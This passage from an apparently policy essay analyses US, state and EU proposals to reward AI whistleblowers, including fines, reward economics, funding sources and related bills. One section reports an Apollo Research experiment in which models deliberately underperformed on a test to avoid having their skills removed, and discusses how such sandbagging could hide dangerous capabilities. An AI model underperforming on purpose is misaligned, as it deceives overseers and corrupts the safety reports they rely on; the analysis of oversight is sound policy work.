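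In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, Legal 500 reports. This procedure lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote or long debate, unless a senator objects. Earlier that month, Senator John Kennedy had tried the same thing with a bill requiring developers to install a kill switch in advanced AI systems. Senator Rand Paul objected because he thought Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

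Grassley's attempt evidently failed too, since his bill was still pending in early November. A failed request of this kind is weak evidence of how many senators would vote for a bill. But the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to be reintroduced.

### The House draft and its daily fines

The US House of Representatives' discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would supply most of the rules that the Senate bill lacks. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer would have to publish each assessment of catastrophic risk it carried out under its safety framework, along with the results. It couldn't knowingly make an inaccurate statement about such a risk or convey a false impression of it. Each day that a violation continued could bring a separate fine of up to $1 million.

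The total penalty depends on which duty the company broke. If it left out a test result it had to publish, the violation arguably continues until it publishes the result. A company that made a false statement could argue that the violation happened only on the day it published the report. If a court agreed, the maximum penalty in the earlier 90-day example would fall from $90 million to $1 million, and the whistleblower's share would fall with it.

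The draft's whistleblower clause offers the same remedies as the Senate bill, and no awards. Its definition of an "AI violation" is narrower, covering only breaches of federal law. The clause covers reports of danger by cross-referencing the law that protects federal employees, which mentions danger to public health or safety but not to national security. That law was written for people who report on government agencies, and a company could argue that it doesn't fit reports about private businesses. On the other hand, the cross-reference avoids the words "failure to appropriately respond".

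The draft also sets up a confidential channel for reporting serious safety incidents to the director of a federal AI center. The director must read reports from developers but only "may" read those from members of the public, so a report that an employee files on her own could go unread. Only the Attorney General, or a state attorney general who opts in to receive incident reports, could sue for a fine.

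The draft has since been split into separate bills. Its safety rules for frontier developers are now in the FRONTIER Act, which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Saxena. Whether that bill keeps the daily fine matters most for a future award program, because without the fine, a federal award for a single violation would be as small as one under California law.

### What federal preemption would do to state fines

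The House draft would also stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. It defines development as everything before release, including the decision whether a model is safe enough to release. States could still enforce general laws and rules about how people use AI. Saxena reports that the office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the draft, says the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

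A state award program funded by SB 53 fines would then lose its funding. An employee might still be better off under the federal rules, because the federal fine can grow by $1 million a day and a state attorney general who opted in could sue for it. General state whistleblower laws would still apply. It is less clear whether SB 53's own protection for safety staff would, since a company could argue that it is part of a law about developing models.

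The timing could cause a bigger problem, because for up to a year a developer might be free of the state rules and have no federal duty to publish a given test. Preemption would apply as soon as the draft became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. The duty to publish test results covers only assessments carried out under such a framework.

The federal rules and the preemption clause would both expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Three years is short for a reward program, given how long SEC cases take. A general federal statute preserves fines companies have already incurred under an expired law, so a whistleblower wouldn't lose a case just because it outlasted the rules. But if the rules expired, staff couldn't report conduct in the fourth year as a violation of them.

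President Trump has also tried to restrict state AI laws without Congress. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order that tells federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state rules, and in some cases to consider withholding grants from the states that have them. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states". The order doesn't cancel SB 53 by itself, but the threat of a federal lawsuit could make a state attorney general more reluctant to bring a novel case, and without a case there would be no fine to share.

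### Dangers that break no law

Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose own test shows that its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks after some jailbreaking. The company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around, releases the model and publicly misrepresents the test. Writing in June 2025, they doubted that the company had clearly broken any law, but argued that an employee who reported it should be protected anyway. They compare AI to online file sharing, where courts were still deciding what was legal in 2005, six years after Napster started.

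SB 53 has since made some misleading statements about AI risk illegal in California, but it may not cover the ones in this example. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The attacks in the example would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Unless losing that infrastructure also killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, the company could mislead the public about the attacks without breaking SB 53. The House draft uses the same thresholds.

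Anti-retaliation protection can cover a case like this fairly easily, because the law only has to bar the employer from punishing the worker. A reward is harder because the company has broken no rule, so nobody can fine it. If the government wants to pay, it has to find money other than a fine and decide for itself whether the report was worth paying for.

There is a good case for paying people to report AI safety failures that break no existing rule. The worst failures may be ones that no legislator has thought of, and a program that pays only for breaches of existing rules encourages staff to look for paperwork offences. Payment would also come sooner, because nobody would have to wait for a court, and the employee could still earn something if the company fixed the problem at once.

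In a fraud case, a court or a settlement establishes that the company did something wrong, and the size of the sanction gives some indication of how serious it was. Neither check would exist if an official paid $1 million for a report of a "substantial and specific danger". Officials might disagree about whether the ambiguous biology test from the previous section was a danger, so an employee couldn't predict whether her report would qualify. The company would have no hearing in which to dispute the finding. An administration could also pay generously for reports about a developer it disliked and reject every report about one it relied on.

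Legislators can avoid much of this by making it illegal to hide a danger, even if the danger itself remains legal. An official then only has to compare the company's records with its public report, which is much easier than deciding how dangerous a model is. This approach suits the withheld-test case well. The ship-pollution law already works this way, and so would the House draft.

Paying people to report violations does little about a company that publishes an alarming result and releases the model anyway, though there is less need to pay someone to reveal what the public already knows. A bigger problem is that developers write much of the rule themselves. SB 53 fines a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so a developer that promises ten difficult tests risks a fine more than one that promises two easy ones. A large reward would increase that risk and give companies another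 reason to promise less. A regulator could prevent this by setting a minimum list of tests, but it would have to keep the list up to date.

For dangers outside any rule, I would keep payments small and let an independent panel of experts make them under criteria published in advance.

 A modest payment would still cover a lawyer's bill or a few months without work, and it would give people less reason to exaggerate.

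### Failures nobody has noticed

A reward can only draw out information that somebody already has. If a developer never ran a biology test, no employee has a result to report. Sometimes the evidence is split among several people, and each piece looks harmless on its own. One engineer sees strange entries in a log, another sees an unusually low test score, and neither knows what the other saw.

An AI system may also hide a failure from its developers. In a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, some models deliberately gave wrong answers on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead to the removal of their skills. If a model did the same on a biology test, the developer would publish a reassuring score and everyone who worked on the report would believe it, so there would be no witness to pay. The developer would probably not have committed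 a violation either, because SB 53 and the House draft both excuse statements made reasonably and in good faith.

The duty to report incidents doesn't help uncover hidden failures, since the 15-day deadline in the House draft starts only when the developer discovers an incident. A company that looks less carefully therefore has less to report. Finding them requires people whose job is to search, such as the independent auditors in the House draft, or outsiders who hope to earn a bounty. A whistleblower reward becomes useful once one of these people has found a failure and the company tries to conceal it.

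### The withheld-test case under each law

Suppose the developer is large, sells the model in both states and the EU, and ran the biology test under its published safety framework. Suppose also that New York's law has taken effect. The last column shows what the employee would receive if each law paid 10 to 30 percent of the maximum fine, with no minimum threshold.

| Law | Does leaving out the test break it? | The company's best defence | Hypothetical award |
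|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably | The model's help wasn't "expert-level" | $100,000–300,000 for one violation |
| RAISE Act | Probably, if the report is false as a result | The statement was reasonable | $100,000–300,000 for a first violation |
| EU AI Act | Probably, if the company also kept the test from the AI Office | The AI Office had the result, even though the public didn't | €30–90 million if annual revenue is €10 billion |
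| House draft | Yes, if the test showed a catastrophic risk | The test wasn't part of the framework | $9–27 million after 90 days |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | No, because it sets no rules on publishing tests | None needed | Nothing |

The definitions matter more than the table shows. SB 53 counts a biological risk as catastrophic only if the model gives "expert-level" assistance, and the company could say that the model helped its volunteers no more than a good textbook would have. The test in the House draft is instead whether the assistance is publicly available. Five of the 20 volunteers who had only the internet succeeded, which would be important evidence on that point.

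The company might also say that the test was an informal experiment outside its framework. If that were true, the company wouldn't have to publish the result under the House draft, although it still couldn't knowingly give a false impression of the risk. The employee would need evidence linking the test to the framework, such as a test plan or an email from the manager who ordered the test.

If someone forgot to include the result, the rule against knowingly misleading the public wouldn't apply. But the company could still owe a fine under the draft's separate duty to publish results, which doesn't require that the omission be knowing. An honest mistake would be much harder to punish under the False Claims Act or as securities fraud.

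The draft lets a developer redact details that would endanger the public, as long as it marks and explains each redaction and keeps the original for five years. The company could therefore legally have kept the dangerous parts of the test secret. To show that the company didn't use this option, the employee needs only the date of the test, proof that the test was part of the framework, and the published report with no redactions marked. She could give an investigator all three without revealing any of the test prompts.

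## How large a reward must be and who would fund it

Whether an award would bring the employee in the withheld-test case forward depends on what she stands to lose and how likely the money is to arrive. If she weighs these things coldly, she reports when

*p* × *s* × *F* × *d* + *M* > *L*.

Here *p* is the chance that her report leads to a sanction the government collects, *s* is her share and *F* is the size of the sanction. *d* is the discount for waiting. At 5 percent a year, a dollar that arrives in five years is worth about 78 cents today. *M* is the monetary value she places on doing the right thing. *L* is the loss she expects from reporting, after allowing for the chance that her employer leaves her alone or a court compensates her.

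The formula leaves out her attitude to risk. Under it, a one-in-ten chance of $14 million is worth the same as a guaranteed $1.4 million, but most people would much rather have the guaranteed money.

### An AI engineer's calculation

Suppose the employee is an engineer who earns $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity, like the self-reported Anthropic median that Ganz and Koch cite. The other numbers are assumptions. She expects to lose two years' pay, so *L* is about $1.11 million. She thinks her report has a 10 percent chance of leading to a collected sanction, half the earlier estimate for a case in which a rule clearly applies. Her share would be 30 percent, the most the SEC pays. *M* is set to zero, which leaves out her conscience.

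If she were paid immediately, the sanction would have to be about $37 million. If she had to wait five years, at an annual discount rate of 5 percent, it would have to be about $47 million, and her award would be $14.2 million. By September 2023 the SEC had awarded almost $2 billion to nearly 400 people, an average of about $5 million each, though a few very large awards raise that average.

She couldn't count on 30 percent either, because the SEC presumes the maximum only for awards of up to $5 million. At the 10 percent minimum, the sanction would have to be about $142 million. If she got 30 percent but her lawyer took a third of it, the sanction would have to be $71 million.

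Two years' pay is a guess, but it is close to what Dey and colleagues' findings on relators would imply. If the engineer lost a year's pay and then earned 8.6 percent less for ten years, the loss would be worth about $900,000 today. Upper managers in their study had higher incomes five years after reporting, so a research director might need a smaller reward than a junior engineer.

Her pay may also be higher than the survey's self-reported figures, which imply only about $240,000 to $312,000 in cash. Anthropic has advertised a software job with a base salary of $320,000 to $405,000, plus equity. Expected growth in the value of her equity matters even more. If half her pay is equity and she expects its price to triple, *L* doubles to $2.2 million, and so does the necessary sanction.

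### Probability and conscience

The table gives the sanction that would be just large enough for her to report, with a 30 percent share and a five-year wait.

| Chance of a collected sanction | *M* = 0 | *M* = $500,000 | *M* = $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $95 million | $52 million | $9.7 million |
| 10% | $47 million | $26 million | $4.8 million |
| 20% | $24 million | $13 million | $2.4 million |
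| 50% | $9.5 million | $5.2 million | $1.0 million |

Doubling the chance of success halves the sanction a whistleblower needs for reporting to be worthwhile. Removing the five-year wait reduces it by only about a fifth, so an agency that wants more reports should prioritize winning cases over resolving them faster.

The chance of success also depends on who runs the agency. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, says SEC enforcement has moderated under the current administration but warns that the time limit for bringing fraud cases will outlast that administration. If today's officials gave her a 5 percent chance, she would need a sanction of $95 million. If their successors gave her a 10 percent chance but took three years longer, she would need about $55 million, even though she would wait eight years for her money.

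Conscience has its largest effect when *M* is close to *L*. A reward makes a difference only if her *M* is below $1.11 million, because above that she would report for nothing. But some of the experiments on crowding out suggest that the offer of money might weaken her sense of duty, in which case part of the reward would only make up for that loss. At a 10 percent chance of success, a fall in *M* from $500,000 to zero raises the necessary sanction from $26 million to $47 million.

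### Givati's theory of rewards

The formula describes one employee's decision. In *Of Snitches and Riches*, Givati (2017) instead looks for the smallest reward that would deter a company from breaking the law. In his model, the reward should rise with the reporter's personal losses (a higher *L*) and with the chance that a true report fails (a lower *p*). For example, he says young employees at a start-up may need larger rewards than car workers close to retirement because they have more future earnings to lose. AI engineers are much more like the start-up employees.

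The reward should also be larger when the company's gain from the violation is large relative to the sanction. If the sanction is low, a company will obey only if it thinks somebody is very likely to report a violation, and a larger reward is needed to persuade more witnesses to come forward. Minor violations can therefore require larger rewards than serious ones. But an award set as a percentage of the sanction is smallest when the sanction is low.

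A reward can be large enough to make the engineer report and still fail to deter her employer. Suppose the developer gains $10 million by releasing the model without publishing the withheld test. If the sanction is $47 million and a report has a 10 percent chance of succeeding, the developer's expected penalty is $4.7 million, less than its gain, even if it knows that she will report. If a better-staffed regulator raised the chance to 25 percent, the expected penalty would be $11.75 million and the violation would be unprofitable at the same reward.

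More surprisingly, Givati argues that the reward should be higher when false reports are more likely to succeed. A company that may be penalized for something it didn't do has less reason to obey the law, and a larger reward restores that incentive by bringing in more true reports. But in Buccirossi and colleagues' model, a large enough reward also makes lying profitable. In Givati's earlier article, *A theory of whistleblower rewards*, however, the best reward doesn't keep rising with the risk of false reports or with how much the reporter personally stands to lose.

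He also complains that none of his three factors appears in the rules the SEC and the tax authorities use to set awards. This is slightly unfair to the SEC, which may consider unique hardships the whistleblower suffered. But it can do this only within the 10 to 30 percent range, so an engineer who loses $1 million may get the same award as a clerk who loses $50,000.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's equity

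In April 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems became more powerful. He had already earned nearly $2 million in equity, which made up 85 percent of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI Exodus*. OpenAI's exit papers put that equity at risk unless he signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and he refused.

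Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. But Kokotajlo had to decide before he knew that OpenAI would back down.

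Nobody was offering him a reward, so only *M* and *L* mattered. If he was sure he would lose the equity, doing right was worth at least $2 million to him. If he thought OpenAI had only an even chance of carrying out the threat, it was worth at least $1 million. Both figures are far above the zero in the engineer's calculation. His choice is weak evidence about his former colleagues, though, because anyone who signed the agreement had also promised not to mention it.

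Without that conviction, someone with $2 million at stake would need a sanction of about $85 million, on the same assumptions. A law voiding such clauses would remove the obstacle without anyone having to pay a reward.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 cost him no vested equity. He left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He also still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Axios calls him a whistleblower, but he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was warning about where the industry is heading, which no award program pays people to do.

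Companies can reduce this kind of loss themselves. OpenAI ended its vesting restriction for new hires in December 2025, according to Fortune's *Amid talent war OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025). OpenAI seems to have done this to compete for staff, but a recent recruit should now lose less by leaving early.

### Making it cheaper to report

Each $100,000 that the law takes off *L* reduces the sanction the engineer needs by about $4.3 million. If she could be certain of recovering all her equity, *L* would fall by $490,000 to $635,000, and the necessary sanction would fall from $47 million to between $20 million and $27 million. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let her recover lost equity already. They want statutes to make this explicit, because a probable recovery does little to reassure an employee deciding whether to report.

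An engineer on a work visa has more to lose. She normally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave the country, which is much less time than a retaliation case takes. Ganz and Koch propose letting her stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe the conduct she reported took place. Beri and Baker suggest S visas, which the United States gives to some witnesses and informants who help law enforcement.

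A court order that keeps a whistleblower in her job while her case continues would protect her salary, visa and vesting schedule. Ganz and Koch propose that courts grant this order as soon as she shows reasonable cause to believe that her employer retaliated, and keep it in force during any appeal. Back pay at the end of the case would help her less if she had already had to leave the country.

The Institute for Law & AI calls a ban on retaliation an efficient way to encourage reports. Such a ban is the only one of these measures that helps when a danger breaks no law. In that case *F* is zero, and the employee will report only if *M* is greater than *L*. But even a good law leaves some of the loss, because an employer can quietly warn others against hiring her. In an interview for Whistleblower Network News' *International Criticism of Whistleblower Rewards Shown to Be Unsubstantiated*,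 the law professor Iwasaki wants rewards to cover the risks that legal protection doesn't remove.

### When a reward is too large

A very large reward could give managers a reason to hide problems from employees. Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng built a model in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who can then fix it or report it. With a moderate reward, the manager tells the worker, who usually fixes the defect. With a very large one, the worker would rather report it, so the manager says nothing, and both repairs and reports decline. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* notes that this result is theoretical and not based on data from real companies.

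The model fits some AI failures better than others. A manager can't hide the result of a test from the engineer who ran it, but he can keep her from learning that the company left the result out of the safety report, or assign the next sensitive test to someone with a large equity stake.

*How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a similar limit in Iwasaki's model. In the model, employees who can easily raise a problem inside the company do so while the outside reward is moderate, because they would rather prevent the crime than suffer for exposing it. Once the reward passes a certain size, most of them say nothing internally and wait to collect it. Dey and colleagues did not find this effect, but the court rulings they studied may not have raised rewards that far.

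*Preventing Government Overpayments to Qui Tam Plaintiffs* (2020), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, proposes capping payments to relators at $15 million and argues that this would be incentive enough. The engineer's $14.2 million award would fall just under the cap. But if her chance of success were below about 9.5 percent, the capped award would be too small to persuade her to report, however large the sanction. A cap is therefore reasonable if agencies usually act on good reports, but it does harm if they seldom act on them.

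### Percentages, fixed prizes and early payments

Percentage awards are simple to calculate and come out of the money recovered. Before 2006, American tax officials could choose whether to reward an informant, and could pay at most 15 percent of what they collected. Congress then guaranteed 15 to 30 percent in large cases and let informants appeal. One informant, the former banker Bradley Birkenfeld, later received $104 million. An award that large attracts attention, but it is more than seven times what the engineer would need. In a small case, the same percentages might not cover her rent while she looked for work.

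A fixed prize separates the payment from the fine. The State Department's Rewards for Justice program, for example, offers up to $10 million, at officials' discretion, for information about people who attack critical infrastructure for foreign governments. Suppose an AI regulator promised a set sum to anyone who proved that a developer had hidden a test, and the engineer thought she had a 50 percent chance of receiving it within a year. A prize of about $2.3 million would be enough for her, compared with $14.2 million under the percentage scheme, because she would be more likely to get the money and would get it sooner.

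*Financial Rewards for Whistleblowers in the Fight Against Economic Crime* (2025) describes a discretionary model in which a regulator can pay even if no successful prosecution follows. The weakness of this model is that somebody has to decide what counts as proof without a court's help. Most countries that reward reports of economic crime in the private sector have instead chosen schemes more like the SEC's.

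Paying part of the reward early is a compromise. When Ontario's securities regulator launched its program in 2016, it allowed awards of up to C$1.5 million even if it never collected the penalty, and made larger awards depend on collection. An AI program could pay even earlier. If it paid the engineer $500,000 once staff had confirmed her evidence, and she saw a 50 percent chance of that happening within a year, the offer would be worth about $240,000 to her today. If she could also receive a percentage award later, the sanction needed to make reporting worthwhile for her would fall from $47 million to about $37 million.

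An early payment also reaches people when they are most likely to be out of work. The agency would lose the money if the case later failed, so it should probably pay only after it has obtained the company's own records.

### Who would pay

A government can pay a percentage award out of the fine, but fixed prizes and early payments need money from somewhere else.

| Source | Who pays | When money is available | Incentive it creates |
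|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the fine | The company that broke the law | After the government collects | Employees and lawyers look for violations with large fines |
| Fund built from past fines | Earlier violators | At once, if the fund isn't empty | The agency has to keep fining companies to refill it |
| Levy on developers | All developers, including honest ones | From the start | Developers lobby for small awards |
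| General taxation | The public | After the legislature approves it | Officials pay little to protect other programs |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Whenever they choose | Employees raise the dangers that donors care about |
| Company bounty | The developer | After it accepts a report | The company pays for flaws it wants to know about |

Relators and witnesses to ship pollution receive a share of the money from their own cases. The SEC pays rewards from a fund built from past sanctions, but a new AI program would start with an empty fund, and its first fine might be years away. California's fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation, would fill the fund very slowly.

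A levy on developers would solve the problem of the first few years. Britain's financial regulators already charge the firms they supervise for the cost of regulation, though those fees don't pay for whistleblower rewards. If five developers each had annual revenue of $20 billion, a levy of 0.01 percent would raise $10 million a year, enough for about four prizes of $2.3 million. The legislature could set higher rates for developers with a record of violations, as insurers do for bad drivers. It would have to adjust the rates slowly, because a sudden increase for one company could reveal that somebody there had reported it.

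Asking taxpayers to contribute is fair because they would benefit from safer models. But a government that wanted to protect a favoured developer could underfund the program without changing the law, and voters may dislike giving millions to people who already earn half a million a year. Starting the fund with a levy and replenishing it with fines would reduce both problems.

Donors can act faster than other funders and can reward reports of conduct that broke no law. If they paid for successful accusations, however, a company's lawyers would tell the court that activists had bought the witness, and that argument would be stronger if a donor owned shares in a rival developer. So far, donors have mostly helped AI whistleblowers with their costs.

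### Defence grants

*AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, a guide from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, lists three organisations that offer free legal advice and grants. LASST pays legal expenses related to warnings about AI safety. Psst.org and The Signals Network have a broader remit and can also help with living costs during a case, psychological care, physical security and finding a new job. Each organisation chooses its own cases and decides how much to give.

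A retaliation case commonly costs between $20,000 and $200,000 in legal fees, according to AIWI. The engineer's *L* has so far included only lost pay. Adding a $200,000 legal bill would raise the sanction she needs from $47 million to about $56 million, and a grant that covered the bill would remove that increase. A grant of that size would not replace two years of an AI engineer's pay, and the funds don't usually cover living costs for long.

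A whistleblower can receive a defence grant whether or not the government ever fines the company, and the amount doesn't grow with the violation, so the grant gives her no reason to wait or exaggerate. It can also help her when the danger she reports is legal, or when she only wants to ask a lawyer whether to report. Psst.org can match her concerns with those of other workers so they can come forward together, which makes it harder for a company to single one of them out.

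The organisations won't support disclosures of illegally obtained information, so an engineer should ask for advice before she copies any files. She may also need savings. LASST doesn't require whistleblowers to prove financial need, but it covers only legal matters in the United States and prefers to reimburse expenses rather than pay them upfront, according to AIWI's *LASST*.

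## Proposals to pay for reports about AI developers

Proposals to pay AI staff for reports are at an early stage. Two researchers have outlined a reward program for breaches of AI law, and the Senate has passed a bill to reward reports of smuggled AI chips. Legislators have also proposed rewards in related fields, such as privacy. Defence grants help whistleblowers through disputes with their employers, but don't pay them for their reports.

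Any proposal to pay for reports about AI developers can fail if it depends on a law that doesn't exist, pays too little, sends the reports to someone who can't judge them, or relies on an agency that is reluctant to act.

### An AI whistleblower office

Beri and Baker propose a government office that would take reports about the whole AI industry. When a report led to a sanction, the office would pay the whistleblower a percentage of the money collected. They start from the SEC's range of 10 to 30 percent but suggest paying more unless the sanctions are very large, because AI staff may be giving up lucrative careers in a small industry where people know each other. They would consider paying auditors less, since finding violations is already their job. When they wrote, they knew of only one other paper on designing whistleblower policy for AI, a more theoretical one by Wu (2025).

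A higher reward percentage can't make up for a small fine. Even if the employee in the withheld-test case received all of California's $1 million maximum fine, she would get less than the $1.11 million that the engineer in the previous section expected to lose. Beri and Baker also think the reward must stay below the sanction. Otherwise a company and an employee could break the law together, pay the fine, collect the larger reward and split the difference. They recommend sanctions high enough to cancel what a company gains by breaking the law, and the size of the rewards they propose depends more on that recommendation than on the percentage.

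Whistleblowers could report anonymously through a lawyer, as they can at the SEC, or through an online platform. The platform would help an engineer without a lawyer, as long as investigators could send her questions through it. The office would also need good cybersecurity to protect her identity.

Beri and Baker want the office to be well staffed, and cite an estimate that the SEC's program has only 30 to 50 people to sort its tips. Even with 50, each person would have to sort 520 of the 26,000 tips from fiscal 2026, or about two every working day. They note that the SEC and CFTC programs started slowly, possibly because few people had heard of them. To avoid a similar slow start, AI companies might have to tell their staff about the office in mandatory training.

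Part of the office would advise employees who may not be sure whether they have seen a violation. But an official who gives this advice could have trouble keeping what an employee says secret from colleagues who investigate AI companies. The office would have to separate advising from investigating and promise that a request for advice doesn't count as a report until the employee agrees.

Beri and Baker also imagine an international program for reporting governments that break an agreement on AI. Paying a percentage of the fine would work poorly there, because governments are hard to fine. The countries in the agreement would probably have to pay fixed prizes from a shared fund.

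The office would have little to do until legislators passed AI laws with substantial fines. Like the SEC's program, it would achieve nothing in cases officials decided not to pursue.

### Reports to a regulator that approves models

Approval regulation, for example, would give such an office more law to enforce. Under this kind of regulation, a company can't sell a product until a regulator has accepted the evidence that it is safe. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a version for frontier AI based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft.

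Under one proposal, a developer would need the regulator's permission before training a very large model. During training, the developer and regulator would agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments, the regulator would check the results, and the model could go on sale only if it met every requirement. The proposal also recommends stronger federal protection for whistleblowers by the time the system starts.

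Insiders would still matter under this system. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment as a major challenge, such as a company using an uncertified model internally. Outsiders may never see that, but the staff who use the model would. In the withheld-test case, an agreed list of experiments would also make the omission easier to prove. The regulator would easily notice if the biology test was on the list but missing from the results. If the test wasn't on the list, the employee could show that the developer withheld evidence against its own application.

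Rewards would be harder to fit into an approval law. The regulator would naturally respond to a whistleblower's report by refusing or withdrawing approval, which protects the public immediately but brings in no fine for her to share. The law should therefore offer a fixed payment when a report leads the regulator to change its decision about a model. The whistleblower would still depend on the regulator being willing to change its decision.

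### Smuggled AI chips

Congress has come closest to rewarding AI-related reports on export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces these controls. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* shows how legislators might write a reward for reports about AI, although chip smuggling is a different offence from hiding a safety test.

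Almost any individual could claim a reward, including foreigners, which matters because smuggled chips often pass through dealers abroad. The main exceptions would be federal employees doing their jobs and people on certain government blacklists. If a report led to a fine, the Secretary of Commerce could pay the whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of what the government collected. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation.

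Whistleblowers in this field can't easily use an existing program. The Treasury's FinCEN rewards reports about sanctions and money laundering, but violations of the main export-control law "do not fit cleanly" within its program, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). The law firm that runs the site would gain clients from the bill, but its legal point seems sound. AI staff face a similar problem if they try to report a safety failure through the SEC's program.

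The awards could be large. Senator Mark Warner's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals worth more than $100 million each (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). Export law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of a transaction, so a $100 million sale could lead to a $200 million fine and an award of $20 million to $60 million. But a smuggler can empty a shell company before the government collects anything. A frontier developer would find it much harder to avoid paying because it has offices, customers and investors.

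In its *Issue Brief*, IAPS, an AI policy think tank, expects the program to pay for itself through new penalties. That is plausible if the bureau has enough investigators to use the reports. But Lawfare describes the bureau as already struggling with its responsibilities, which include AI chips, chip-making tools and the diversion of technology to Russia.

In June 2026, Representative Thomas Kean offered a different version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The two versions differ on points that would also matter in an AI program. The right-hand column comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

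| | Senate text | House amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Must the secretary pay? | No, the secretary "may pay" | Yes, the secretary "shall pay" |
| Smallest fine that counts | No minimum | More than $1 million |
| Several whistleblowers who report together | Equal shares | The secretary divides the award |
| Money kept for future awards | The estimated cost of outstanding awards | $100 million, or the cost of pending awards if higher |

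If a report led to a fine of $800,000, a whistleblower could receive up to $240,000 under the Senate text and nothing under the House amendment. If the fine was $2 million and the government collected it, the House amendment would guarantee her at least $200,000, while the Senate text would let the secretary refuse to pay her. The secretary's department promotes American exports, so this discretion could matter in a case against an important exporter. An AI program should set no minimum fine for awards, as in the Senate text, and make payment mandatory, as in the House amendment.

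The House amendment also protects workers better. The Senate text defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the secretary, so a company could argue that an employee who complained only to her manager is not protected. The amendment expressly covers such an employee and forbids employers to impede anyone from contacting the department about a violation.

The reserve matters because fines arrive irregularly. The original text of the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) would have sent any money left after the year's expenses to the Treasury, so an award decided the next January might have had to wait for new fines. Both later versions of the bill fix this. Fines on AI developers would probably be even rarer, so a fund that pays for reports about them would need a reserve too.

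The program in both versions of the bill is supposed to reward reports that lead to a fine or to the forfeiture of property, but the award clauses mention only fines. A warehouse worker whose tip let officials seize a shipment of chips before it left the country might get nothing if nobody was fined. Both versions also copy the SEC's 120-day wait for some compliance staff but add no exception for harm to national security, which the bill is meant to prevent.

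The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the bill by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The Senate passed its version by unanimous consent in May. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) listed three other chip bills that senators had added to their version of the defense bill, but did not list this one. Like the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the chip bill will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by January 3.

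### California's privacy bill

Legislators have started to consider rewards in other fields close to AI, including prediction markets (H.R. 11092, a House bill from November 2026) and personal data (AB 2021, a California bill). Assemblymember Pilar Schiavo introduced the California bill in February, and CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator, sponsored it (CalPrivacy, 2026).

California's AB 2021 would give people who report breaches of the state's privacy law 15 to 33 percent of the fines the regulator collects because of their reports, according to a summary on Mondaq. CalMatters' *AB 2021* (2026) adds that this would be a share of what remained after other payments from the fund, so the real percentage could be lower. The regulator would judge each report and set the award, considering how important the information was and how much the whistleblower helped.

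A whistleblower would need a lawyer, but the regulator could make the company pay a separate penalty to cover the lawyer's reasonable fees. This could be worth more to her than a slightly larger share of the sanction. The engineer in the previous section needed a $71 million sanction if her lawyer took a third of a 30 percent award. If she received 33 percent and the company paid all her lawyer's fees, she would need a sanction of about $43 million.

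The bill drew on the whistleblower recommendations in California's report on frontier AI, but it wouldn't pay anyone for reporting a dangerous model. It might apply to a developer that unlawfully trained a model on personal data, but it would apply to one that hid a biology test only if that developer had also broken privacy law.

LegiScan's *CA AB2021* (2026) records no action after March 2, when the Assembly referred the bill to two committees. California's two-year legislative session ended in August 2026, so the bill almost certainly died without a vote in the full Assembly. Still, the regulator's sponsorship is encouraging, because an agency is less likely to neglect a reward program it asked for than one forced on it.

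### Fine-insured bounties

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a way of enforcing laws that relies much less on agencies. In a fine-insured bounty, the law sets a fixed fine for an offence and requires potential offenders to insure against it. The insurer pays the fine to whoever proves the offence in court.

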